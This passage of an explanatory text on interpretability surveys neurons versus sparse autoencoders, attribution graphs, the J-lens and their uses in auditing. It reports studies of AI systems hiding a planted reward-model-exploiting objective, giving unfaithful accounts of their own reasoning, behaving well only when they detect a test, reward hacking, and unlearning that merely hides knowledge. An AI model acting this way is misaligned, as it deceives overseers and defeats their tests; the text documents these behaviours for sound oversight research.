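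Bushnaq thought that people outside the field had missed this because researchers reported the rise in loss on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing loss takes far more computing power when it is already low, but the two rises look the same on a linear scale. Leo Gao, who had led the work on OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4, largely agreed. Neel Nanda agreed too, though he thought it was hard to convert loss into computing power reliably, and guessed that autoencoders could still be useful.

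The items can also be misleading. Enlarging a dictionary may split one item into several narrower ones, so the list of features depends partly on the size researchers chose. An item may also fail to respond where its label suggests it should. For instance, an item for words beginning with S may not respond to "short" because another item already covers that word. The volume of output is another problem. According to a 2026 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of item activations, many of them "boring" ones about syntax or the choice of a particular word.

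A further objection concerns how researchers score the items. They often have a language model write a description of each item and then check how well the description predicts when the item will be active. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 study in which Thomas Heap and colleagues ran this test on autoencoders for language models with random weights. The average scores were often similar to those for trained models. One possible reason is that text has a structure of its own, which a random network partly preserves. For example, the word "Colorado" produces a distinctive pattern even in a random network, and an item that picks up this pattern can have an accurate description although the network has learned nothing. A high average score therefore can't establish that items reflect learned calculations, though some items in trained models clearly do.

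Despite these problems, few researchers went back to neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the most important neurons of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, with its most important principal components, which are mixtures of neurons that capture most of the variation in the activations. The mixtures gave a more complete account of the network, and participants in a user study found them easier to interpret. Single neurons looked slightly better as units of explanation in language models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers to detect properties of a text from only a few neurons at a time. In early layers, many properties required a combination of neurons, but in middle layers a single neuron was sometimes enough, such as one that responded to French text. In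 January 2026, *NeuronScope*, by Liu, Miao and colleagues, still described "widespread polysemanticity" as the fundamental difficulty in interpreting neurons.

### The classic examples reconsidered

Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected this view in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay that drew wide attention. He argues that he and Olah had misread the examples that convinced him and much of the field. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the famous neuron detects a V shape shared by cat faces and the fronts of cars.

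He also now regards the circuit connecting the car neuron to dog neurons as ordinary generalization and composition. If the network were storing "car" across the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to read the combination, and he reports that none does. He never saw another example of this kind of circuit, and as far as he knows nobody has published one.

The neurons in InceptionV1's last layer really were hard to interpret. Cammarata blames the network's architecture, and says weak tools made the neurons look even worse than they were. He retrained the network with changes that other researchers had devised to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original last layer, but he found 99–100% of those in the new one easily interpretable. This is a serious problem for superposition as an explanation of that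 layer, because the hypothesis says neurons mix features when there are too few neurons, and the new network had no more neurons than the old one.

Cammarata trained networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. This is further evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons causes them to represent arbitrary mixtures of things, because the smallest networks should then have had the most mixtures. Instead, their neurons had coarser meanings. One neuron represented cars of many kinds, for example, while larger networks had several neurons for particular kinds of car. However, these are one researcher's judgements about image networks, and most interest is in language models.

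Cammarata's preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, is that about 90% of "neuron poles" have a single main job, though many of these also do minor things connected with it. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Roughly 7% of poles have two related jobs, and he can't yet explain the remaining 2–4%. The neurons of most current language models multiply two weighted sums, one of which first passes through a curve such as Swish, so their activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Counting poles separately makes the result look better than counting neurons would, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two poles with one job each.

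In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The jump from 1.7% to 90% overstates the progress, because the model, the tools and the definition of success all changed. The earlier project had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL and scored how well the description predicted the neuron's activations. A neuron with one main function can still score badly on that test if the description is poor.

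### One thing or several

The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls it a rough pointer that he included because early reviewers wanted a number. The judgment depends heavily on whether weak activations are included. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. His tool looked only at the preceding words, so it counted some of this neuron's activations as unrelated until he noticed that they occurred where the next word was "boat".

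He cares more about why several things share a neuron, and he explains most of the remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things close to those it already responds to, and then to things close to the new ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things, although each step was small.

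If this is right, polysemantic neurons are much less troublesome. Under superposition, "car" could share a neuron with almost anything that rarely appears alongside it, so knowing one of the neuron's meanings would give a researcher little help in finding the others. Under recursive generalization, the meanings are related, so a researcher who knows one has some idea where to look for the rest. But a long enough chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so an account of how the meanings became related is most convincing if someone has followed the neuron through training, as Cammarata did with some of the least readable neurons in a retrained InceptionV1 with the original design.

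*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use at least five criteria for deciding whether a unit has a single meaning. The unit might respond to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect a particular concept, have a short description, play a single causal role or resist division into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion but not another. For example, "V shape" is a short description of the cat-and-car neuron, but the neuron doesn't reliably detect cats.

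### Tests on language models

Some evidence for neurons predates Cammarata's essay. Researchers at the nonprofit Transluce released *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* in November 2025, and it appeared at a major conference the next year (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They examined how Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion weights, makes verbs agree with their subjects, so that "The parents" leads to "are" and "The parent" to "is". When they replaced the activations of all but about 200 neurons with averages, the model's preference for the right verb was almost unchanged. The preference nearly disappeared when they replaced the activations of those 200 instead. The 200 neurons formed a circuit about as small as the best ones made of autoencoder items.

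Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they measured what a feedforward layer adds to the residual stream instead of its neurons' activations. Each number in that output is a mixture of all the layer's neurons, and Elhage and colleagues had pointed out that single numbers in the residual stream needn't mean anything. A single neuron's activation is more likely to be meaningful, because the nonlinear function applies to each neuron separately. Using activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

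Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap with a better way of choosing neurons. Because integrated gradients had been slow and noisy, the team froze the model's nonlinear factors for each text, much as Golden did, and calculated each neuron's contribution in a single backward pass. They also found small groups of neurons for the separate steps in answering questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One group linked the city to its state, and changing that group's activations changed the answer.

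The main follow-up to Cammarata's essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), came from his company that November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each feedforward layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For every token, the researchers switched off the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations. The loss rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that a neuron's weak activations, whose meaning is least clear, also matter least. But a small rise in loss can correspond to a considerable cut in training compute, as Bushnaq's argument about autoencoders implies.

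Tigges and colleagues then traced which parts of the model activated each neuron and which parts used its output. They grouped the results into modes, meaning distinct roles in the calculation. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the others. One neuron, for example, mainly concerned Colorado but had a rare second mode for tornadoes. By this measure, the model may use a neuron in one way even if the texts that activate it don't resemble one another. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

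AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the task was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. The description "Colorado" should be enough to separate a passage about Denver from one about baking bread, but separating the Denver passage from one about Utah would be a harder test of whether the description is exact. The descriptions also passed a more demanding test, in which the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. Agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

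In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute instead of what activates them. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, so even a neuron that responds to several things always pushes the model in the same direction or the opposite one. To check whether that direction mixes several concepts, they used a tool called the J-lens to read these directions as words. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

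Their best example is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1. It is active for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the output, but an automated description of what activates it doesn't mention the name. The neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture if you consider only its inputs, but its output makes it easy to label. The result supports Cammarata's view of what neurons write, but doesn't show how easily a person could predict when they fire.

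Shone and Dunlap addressed two other reasons for abandoning neurons. The first was that the way a model represents a concept might change from layer to layer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. The second reason was that models spread facts over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model misstate a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but found that most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

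### How much remains to be understood

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% came from one model. *Media Monitor* reported that Cammarata and colleagues planned to publish more technical results, but a group posting on LessWrong soon tested how the finding depends on size. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each model they measured how many of its most active neurons it must keep for each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

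| Family | Number of weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma model had a perfect one-line description, reading the descriptions for a single token would take more than three days at one per second.

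The same group found that Goodfire's own result looks weaker once it includes an expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. The model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other expert models, the neurons seemed selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. When the researchers sorted the same tokens with standard clustering, the neurons looked almost as selective. They hadn't yet checked this in Goodfire's model.

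None of this contradicts Cammarata's main claim, which is about whether neurons have readable meanings. inneratom-ai counted the neurons that matter but had not yet tested their meanings. A narrow question may also involve far fewer neurons than a whole prediction, as the 200 neurons for verb agreement show. But when a calculation involves hundreds of thousands of neurons, understanding each one is of limited help if nobody knows how they work together.

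Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center made a similar complaint. According to *Media Monitor*, he wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90% because the two refer to different things. Someone could know 90% of the words in a foreign language and still be unable to follow a legal argument written in it. Hilton's 0.01% is also a judgement, since there is no agreed way to measure how much of a model people understand.

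Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it made none of the underlying problems easier. "Hunch" fits the October estimates better than the November experiments, which tested specific predictions. Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall understanding of the field. Cammarata himself told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

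The results may also depend on the texts that researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for the same tests on gibberish, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, attempts to bypass its safeguards, and special instructions from developers. Models are most likely to do something unexpected in these situations, where an explanation that works only on ordinary text would be little help. The post proposes that an explanation should tell people more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt.

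Neurons also make up only part of a language model. Attention layers have no neurons of this kind, and all 26 parts of the GPT-2 circuit were attention heads. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects no single tool to be enough, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He considers feedforward layers fairly tractable already but thinks attention and the residual stream need their own methods.

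Goodfire has a financial interest in the outcome because it sells interpretability tools. Latent.Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026) reported that the company had business customers and had raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation. Later that year it held talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's financial interest is a reason to give extra weight to Transluce's earlier results and to checks by outsiders, which are becoming easier. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced that the site had put 8.6 million neurons from nine models online, along with 1.3 million explanations from its users.

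### Training a network to be readable

All these methods try to make sense of models that developers trained to perform well. Developers can also train models to be readable. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has so few connections that a person can trace them one by one. Hinton had shrunk the weights of his family-tree network in 1986 for much the same reason.

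This approach addresses a problem that remains even when neurons are readable. In an ordinary network, a neuron with a clear meaning may have thousands of incoming and outgoing weights that each affect the result slightly, and anyone studying how the network uses that neuron has to decide which weights to ignore.

For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues removed as many parts of a model as they could without its performance falling below a fixed level. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in the first layer computed most of the information the model used later. One responded to any opening quotation mark, and the other was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head used the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copied the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determined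 the closing mark. This mechanism is nearly as easy to follow as the switch network, even though training produced it.

On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved the trade-off between ability and readability. The researchers also had preliminary success using sparse models to explain existing ordinary ones. But they had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for every token.

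## What partial understanding of a large model is good for

Nobody can yet follow everything that a large language model does with a single token, but researchers use the parts they understand to explain answers, search for hidden behaviour and change what a model does. They can also attempt these tasks with less effort by asking the model to explain its answer, testing it on more prompts or telling it what to do. Looking inside the model is worth the extra effort when these simpler methods fail.

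### Tracing one answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, arrived at particular answers. They took the view, usual at the time, that its neurons were too polysemantic to read, so they replaced part of the model with a more readable stand-in:

1. Train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the feedforward layers. A sparse autoencoder copies the activations at one point, whereas a transcoder takes what enters a layer and predicts what comes out, so it can replace the layer's calculation. This one had 30 million features.
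2. Run the original model on a text. Record the proportions in which its attention layers mix information from different tokens, and the errors that the transcoder makes.
3. Build a stand-in for this one text from the transcoder's features, the recorded proportions and the recorded errors. With the errors added back, its output matches the original's.
4. Calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. Freezing the attention proportions makes this easy, as it did in Golden's rewriting, because each contribution is then an activation times a fixed weight.
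5. Delete the weak connections and group similar features by hand.

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram that traces influences from the words of the prompt to the answer. The graph describes the stand-in model, so the researchers treat it as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by suppressing or strengthening features in the original.

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains two routes to this answer. One runs directly from Dallas to Austin, and may reflect a memorised connection between the cities. The other runs from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. To test the second route, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a text about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Arora and colleagues later found a similar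 intermediate step in the neurons of Llama 3.1 without using a transcoder, so the step is probably not an artefact of using one.

The addition example shows more clearly what tracing can offer. When someone asks for 36 + 59, Claude answers 95, and the graph contains two parallel routes to the answer. One estimates the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a range of 88 to 97. The other uses only the last digits, with a feature for "6 plus 9" leading to "ends in 5". The only number in that range ending in 5 is 95, so the two routes together determine the answer without either carrying a one.

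When asked how it got 95, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph shows no sign of it. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own method for doing sums. The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active in lists of references, where the model seems to add a journal's volume number to its founding date to get the year of publication.

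So the easy method, asking the model, gave a wrong account of how it had worked. Claude had explained its answer only after giving it. Written reasoning can still be useful when it comes before the answer, because the steps become part of the model's input and it can use them. But even these steps may mislead. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a calculation that was too hard for it, along with a user's guess at the result, it worked backwards from the guess and wrote down an intermediate value that would lead there.

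They also found that Claude can plan a rhyme in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Changing these features at the line break, but not at other tokens, changed how the second line ended. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder lacked the right features.

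These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues found that without the recorded errors, the stand-in for an 18-layer model gave the same output as the original only about half the time. Reading a graph also took a person several hours, even for prompts of a few dozen words. Like Golden's matrices, a graph can't show why the model moved information from one token to another, which is a large omission for a task such as GPT-2's choice between names.

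### Words that the model might say

A second approach reads a model's intermediate results without tracing where they came from. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced a method for this called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It takes the list of numbers that a model holds for a token at some layer and ranks words by how strongly that list tends to make the model say them, now or later.

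Slightly changing the list at one layer changes the final list for the same token and for the tokens after it. A grid of numbers called the Jacobian gives the size of these changes, so it is a gradient with many outputs instead of one. The researchers computed it for many positions in 1,000 texts and took the average:

J = average of (change in the final list at this or a later token) / (change in this layer's list)

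To read a list h, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's own last step, in which W is the grid of weights that turns a final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

readout = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

Here "norm" rescales the list and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J and so treats every layer as if it used the same coordinates as the final layer. Its readings are often meaningless in earlier layers.

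The lens averages over texts to separate what an activation generally disposes the model to say from what it does in one text. But if an activation raised the score for "spider" by 4 in half of the texts and lowered it by 4 in the others, the average would be 0 and the lens would not show the effect.

In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model wrote only the count, but the lens gave "halfway" and "done", which track the count's progress, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". On other inputs, the lens gave words for a bug in some code and for the biological function of a protein that the model had received only as a sequence of letters.

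The J-lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, which is more directions than an activation has entries. Any activation can therefore be written as a sum of these directions in many different ways, just as the rent data allowed many pairs of weights for two identical columns. To limit the possibilities, the researchers allow only sums of a few directions, none in a negative amount. They call the activations these sums can produce the J-space, and admit the permitted number of directions is somewhat arbitrary.

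The J-space is defined by what the model can report, so the model's ability to report its contents is not a discovery. The more interesting claim is that the model also *reasons* with these contents, and the evidence for this comes from interventions. When researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it had to do without writing anything down. The researchers could also exchange one concept for another by measuring how far an activation pointed in the directions of two words and swapping the two amounts. They left the rest of the activation unchanged, so any change in the answer had to come from the swap.

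Another experiment tested whether training a model to say something in one situation affects how it thinks in another, as it should if the model thinks in terms of what it might say. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the same situations without the interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its J-space, and removing them undid most of the improvement.

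The paper compares the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious access in the brain, meaning the availability of information for report and reasoning. It takes no position on whether models have experiences. The lens's gaps matter more to someone inspecting a model. The lens has no directions for concepts that need several tokens, though the researchers describe extensions for some of these. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. So the absence of "deceive" from the readout is weak evidence that the model isn't deceiving anyone.

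*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes activations in whole sentences instead of single words. It uses two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a description, the other turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. The reward doesn't require the description to be true, but the descriptions became more informative over training on three Claude models. A critical forum post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that the first copy can describe thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which part of the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly acknowledge the risk, since they checked their case studies with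 other methods.

### Searching for a planted objective

Nobody knows what hidden behaviour ordinary models have, so it is hard to judge whether such tools can find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic therefore trained a language model to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in reward models. Reward models are networks that predict how highly people would rate an answer, and developers often use them to train language models. Marks and colleagues taught the model about supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. It went on to exploit others that it had only read about. Further training taught it not to reveal this objective when asked.

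Four teams had three days to find a model's hidden objective. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing its objective. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed.

This is at least as much a success for access to training data as for interpretability, which often gets the credit. The data contained documents that described the flaws, so a team that found those documents was close to the answer regardless of what it learned from the weights. The experiment also had only four teams. It shows that an auditor with full access can find such an objective and suggests that talking to the model may not be enough, but it can't show how much studying the model's internals contributed.

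Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations did better than agents with other tools, and some succeeded without access to the training data. The J-lens also picked up planted objectives. It returned the words "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to produce responses that flawed reward models score highly, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that tended to write malicious code. Someone who already knows the planted objective will recognise these words as clues more easily than an auditor who finds them among thousands of others.

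Comparing two versions of a model makes the search easier. A developer who finetunes a model (trains it further) can look at only what changed. OpenAI's interpretability team has done this with sparse autoencoders. The team first picked out the dictionary items whose activations changed most after a problematic finetuning (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*).

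Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, made the comparison neuron by neuron, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. They also examined models that had gone through "unlearning", a treatment meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. The treated models give wrong answers, so an ordinary test would show that the treatment worked. But evidence from the neurons suggested that most of the methods hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Looking inside is useful here because a model that has forgotten something and one that withholds it can score the same on a test.

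Tests also fail when a model can detect them. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the model had become much better at detecting tests and took the most ethical action when it did. According to the post, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations that represented this awareness. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. Similarly, when the J-lens researchers removed words such as "fake" and "fictional" from a model's J-space, the model showed malicious tendencies that the tests had not revealed.

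The 8% is good evidence that the 0% was misleading, and obtaining that evidence required understanding only one direction in the model. The 8% isn't an estimate of how Sonnet 4.5 behaves in use, because nobody uses a model with part of its activations subtracted, and the change may have had other effects.

### Probes, prompts and steering

Subtracting a direction is an example of steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A common and simple way to find a direction is to subtract the model's average activations on one kind of request from its average activations on another. Suppose two activations average 3 and 1 on harmful requests, and 1 and 1 on harmless ones. The direction is then (2, 0). A program can detect harmful requests by measuring how far new activations point in this direction, and can steer the model by adding the direction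 to its activations or subtracting it.

A linear probe is a slightly more careful detector. It is usually a logistic regression that takes a network's activations as inputs and is fitted to human-labelled examples. In Lipton's terms it is a simple model with uninterpretable inputs, and Haufe's warning about its weights still applies. This hardly matters for detection, because the probe only has to separate the two kinds of request and nobody needs to read its weights.

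In early 2025, DeepMind's team found that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than classifiers built from sparse autoencoders, even when the requests were unfamiliar. The team had expected the autoencoders to cope better with unfamiliar data, because a classifier that uses a few readable dictionary items should rely on the concept itself rather than on accidents of the training examples. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's later review, calls that prediction largely false and reports similarly poor results from using autoencoders for unlearning. The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, which a probe can't do because someone has to label the examples first.

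An even simpler way to steer a model is to write an instruction in the prompt. In a large 2025 benchmark on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, this changed the models' behaviour more effectively than any method that intervened on their activations, and finetuning came second. The best way to detect a concept was the difference between averages, or something close to it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task, though *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) mentions a later paper that disputes this, arguing that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

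Prompting arguably has an unfair advantage over steering because developers train models to follow instructions, but for a practical user that advantage is a reason to use prompts. An instruction works only if the model follows it, though, and when a model already classifies its situation as a likely test, telling it otherwise may well reinforce that classification. Steering against test awareness doesn't rely on the model's training to follow instructions, which is why it usually works less well than prompting but is useful in this case.

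Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, without labelled examples or further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Using them to steer models worked about as well as trained methods did.

| Method | What it needs | Detection | Steering |
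|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction in words | Not compared here | Best on the Gemma benchmark |
| Linear probe or difference of averages | Labelled examples | Best, or close to it | Worse than prompting |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large dictionary trained on activations | Worse than linear probes | Not competitive on the Gemma benchmark |
| Neurons | A way of choosing them | Better than search, usually worse than trained classifiers | About as good as trained methods |

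The rows come from different experiments on different models, so small differences between them are not meaningful. But the method that requires the least understanding of the model tends to perform best whenever people can say in advance what they are looking for.

Probes also take little enough compute to run all the time. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company found a clear signal in models' activations when they cheat. But the usefulness of an alarm depends on how rare cheating is. Suppose a model cheats in one run out of 1,000, and a probe catches 95% of the cheating but also gives a false alarm in 1% of honest runs. In 100,000 runs, it will catch 95 of the 100 cheats and raise 999 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms will be wrong.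 That may be accurate enough for choosing which runs a person should check, but not for automatically punishing a model or a user.

Successful steering also doesn't prove that a direction stands for one concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applies it. He also found pairs of directions that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. He built these directions as counterexamples, and ordinary ones may have more consistent effects. Still, testing a direction at one strength doesn't show that doubling the strength will produce more of the same effect. The J-lens has a similar weakness because it measures the effects of very small changes, which may differ from the effects of larger ones.

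### Concrete tasks or complete understanding

Results like these led DeepMind's team to give up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks, as it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team planned instead to work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and to measure its progress on what it calls proxy tasks. A good proxy task gives a clear result, and success at it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to their real goal. One example is making Sonnet 4.5 behave in a test as it would outside one.

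The team's main evidence was its own experience. It had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they copied activations with a given number of dictionary items. Accuracy improved, but nobody could say how accurate a copy needed to be before it was useful. The team now advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompts, probes and reading a model's written reasoning, and to try more complicated ones only when those fail. Nanda (2025) pointed out in a talk at the time, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that simple steering had worked better than complex methods on Sonnet 4.5.

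Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter doubted that anyone could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work before they did it, and argued that demanding results within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from small improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more specifically that interpretability takes a lot of resources, and that judging it on concrete tasks makes it compete with methods that don't need them. It predicts that the work that survives will be whatever performs best on those tasks, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

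Cammarata offers the opposite strategy. If neurons are readable after all, people could go back to examining them and their connections one by one, with AI agents running many experiments. The descriptions Tigges and colleagues got from such agents are a first step.

Much depends on whether understanding accumulates. If what researchers learn about a neuron's meaning still holds for the next question, each investigation makes later ones easier, and a complete account may eventually be worth the effort even if simple probes do better on every early task. If each question requires a new investigation, the pragmatists are right. There is some evidence that understanding accumulates, since Anthropic built the J-lens for a different purpose and within five months Shone and Dunlap were using it to read neurons in other companies' models. But judging by inneratom-ai's counts, larger models will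 leave researchers with ever more neurons to explain. The pragmatists don't ask anyone to stop pursuing a complete account, and they concede in their post that the more ambitious goals might succeed with enough time and investment.

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious strategies as two of six. The others include studying how models change during training, using models to explain themselves, and handing the research to AI systems. The researchers are cautious about whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They argue that judging a model by its behaviour alone can fail if the model behaves well to deceive its trainers, but that it is unclear whether current methods of looking inside models are enough to deal with this.

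### Finding a fault and ruling one out

In every success in this area, researchers have found something in a model, such as the steps it took to reach an answer, an objective planted in it, or a sign that it recognised it was being tested. A hospital or government that wants to rely on a model needs to know that certain things are absent, and even many such findings do little to show that.

Ordinary testing can at least quantify the risk. If auditors run 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and the model misbehaves in none of them, they can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in less than about 0.3% of such conversations. At a million conversations a day, that could still mean up to about 3,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. Internal methods showed that Sonnet 4.5 didn't, so checking this assumption may be the most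 valuable current use of those methods.

When a probe detects no harm, the model may be harmless, or the examples used to fit the probe may not have included the relevant kind of harm. When a readout shows nothing suspicious, there may still be a problem outside the J-space or in a transcoder's errors. Nobody knows how often such misses happen in a model whose faults are unknown, and someone who hides a behaviour on purpose may be able to make it practically undetectable. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of the field.

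In a 2025 interview quoted in the forum post *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said that interpretability had already achieved useful things, but that he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want from it.

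## Whether explanations help the people who use them

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still not help the person who reads it. To test whether it helps, researchers give the explanation to some people but not others and compare how well they do on a task. One common task is simulation, or predicting the model's output for a new input. This is looser than Lipton's simulatability, because people don't have to work through the model's calculation. Other experiments measure whether people notice when the model is wrong or make better decisions when using it.

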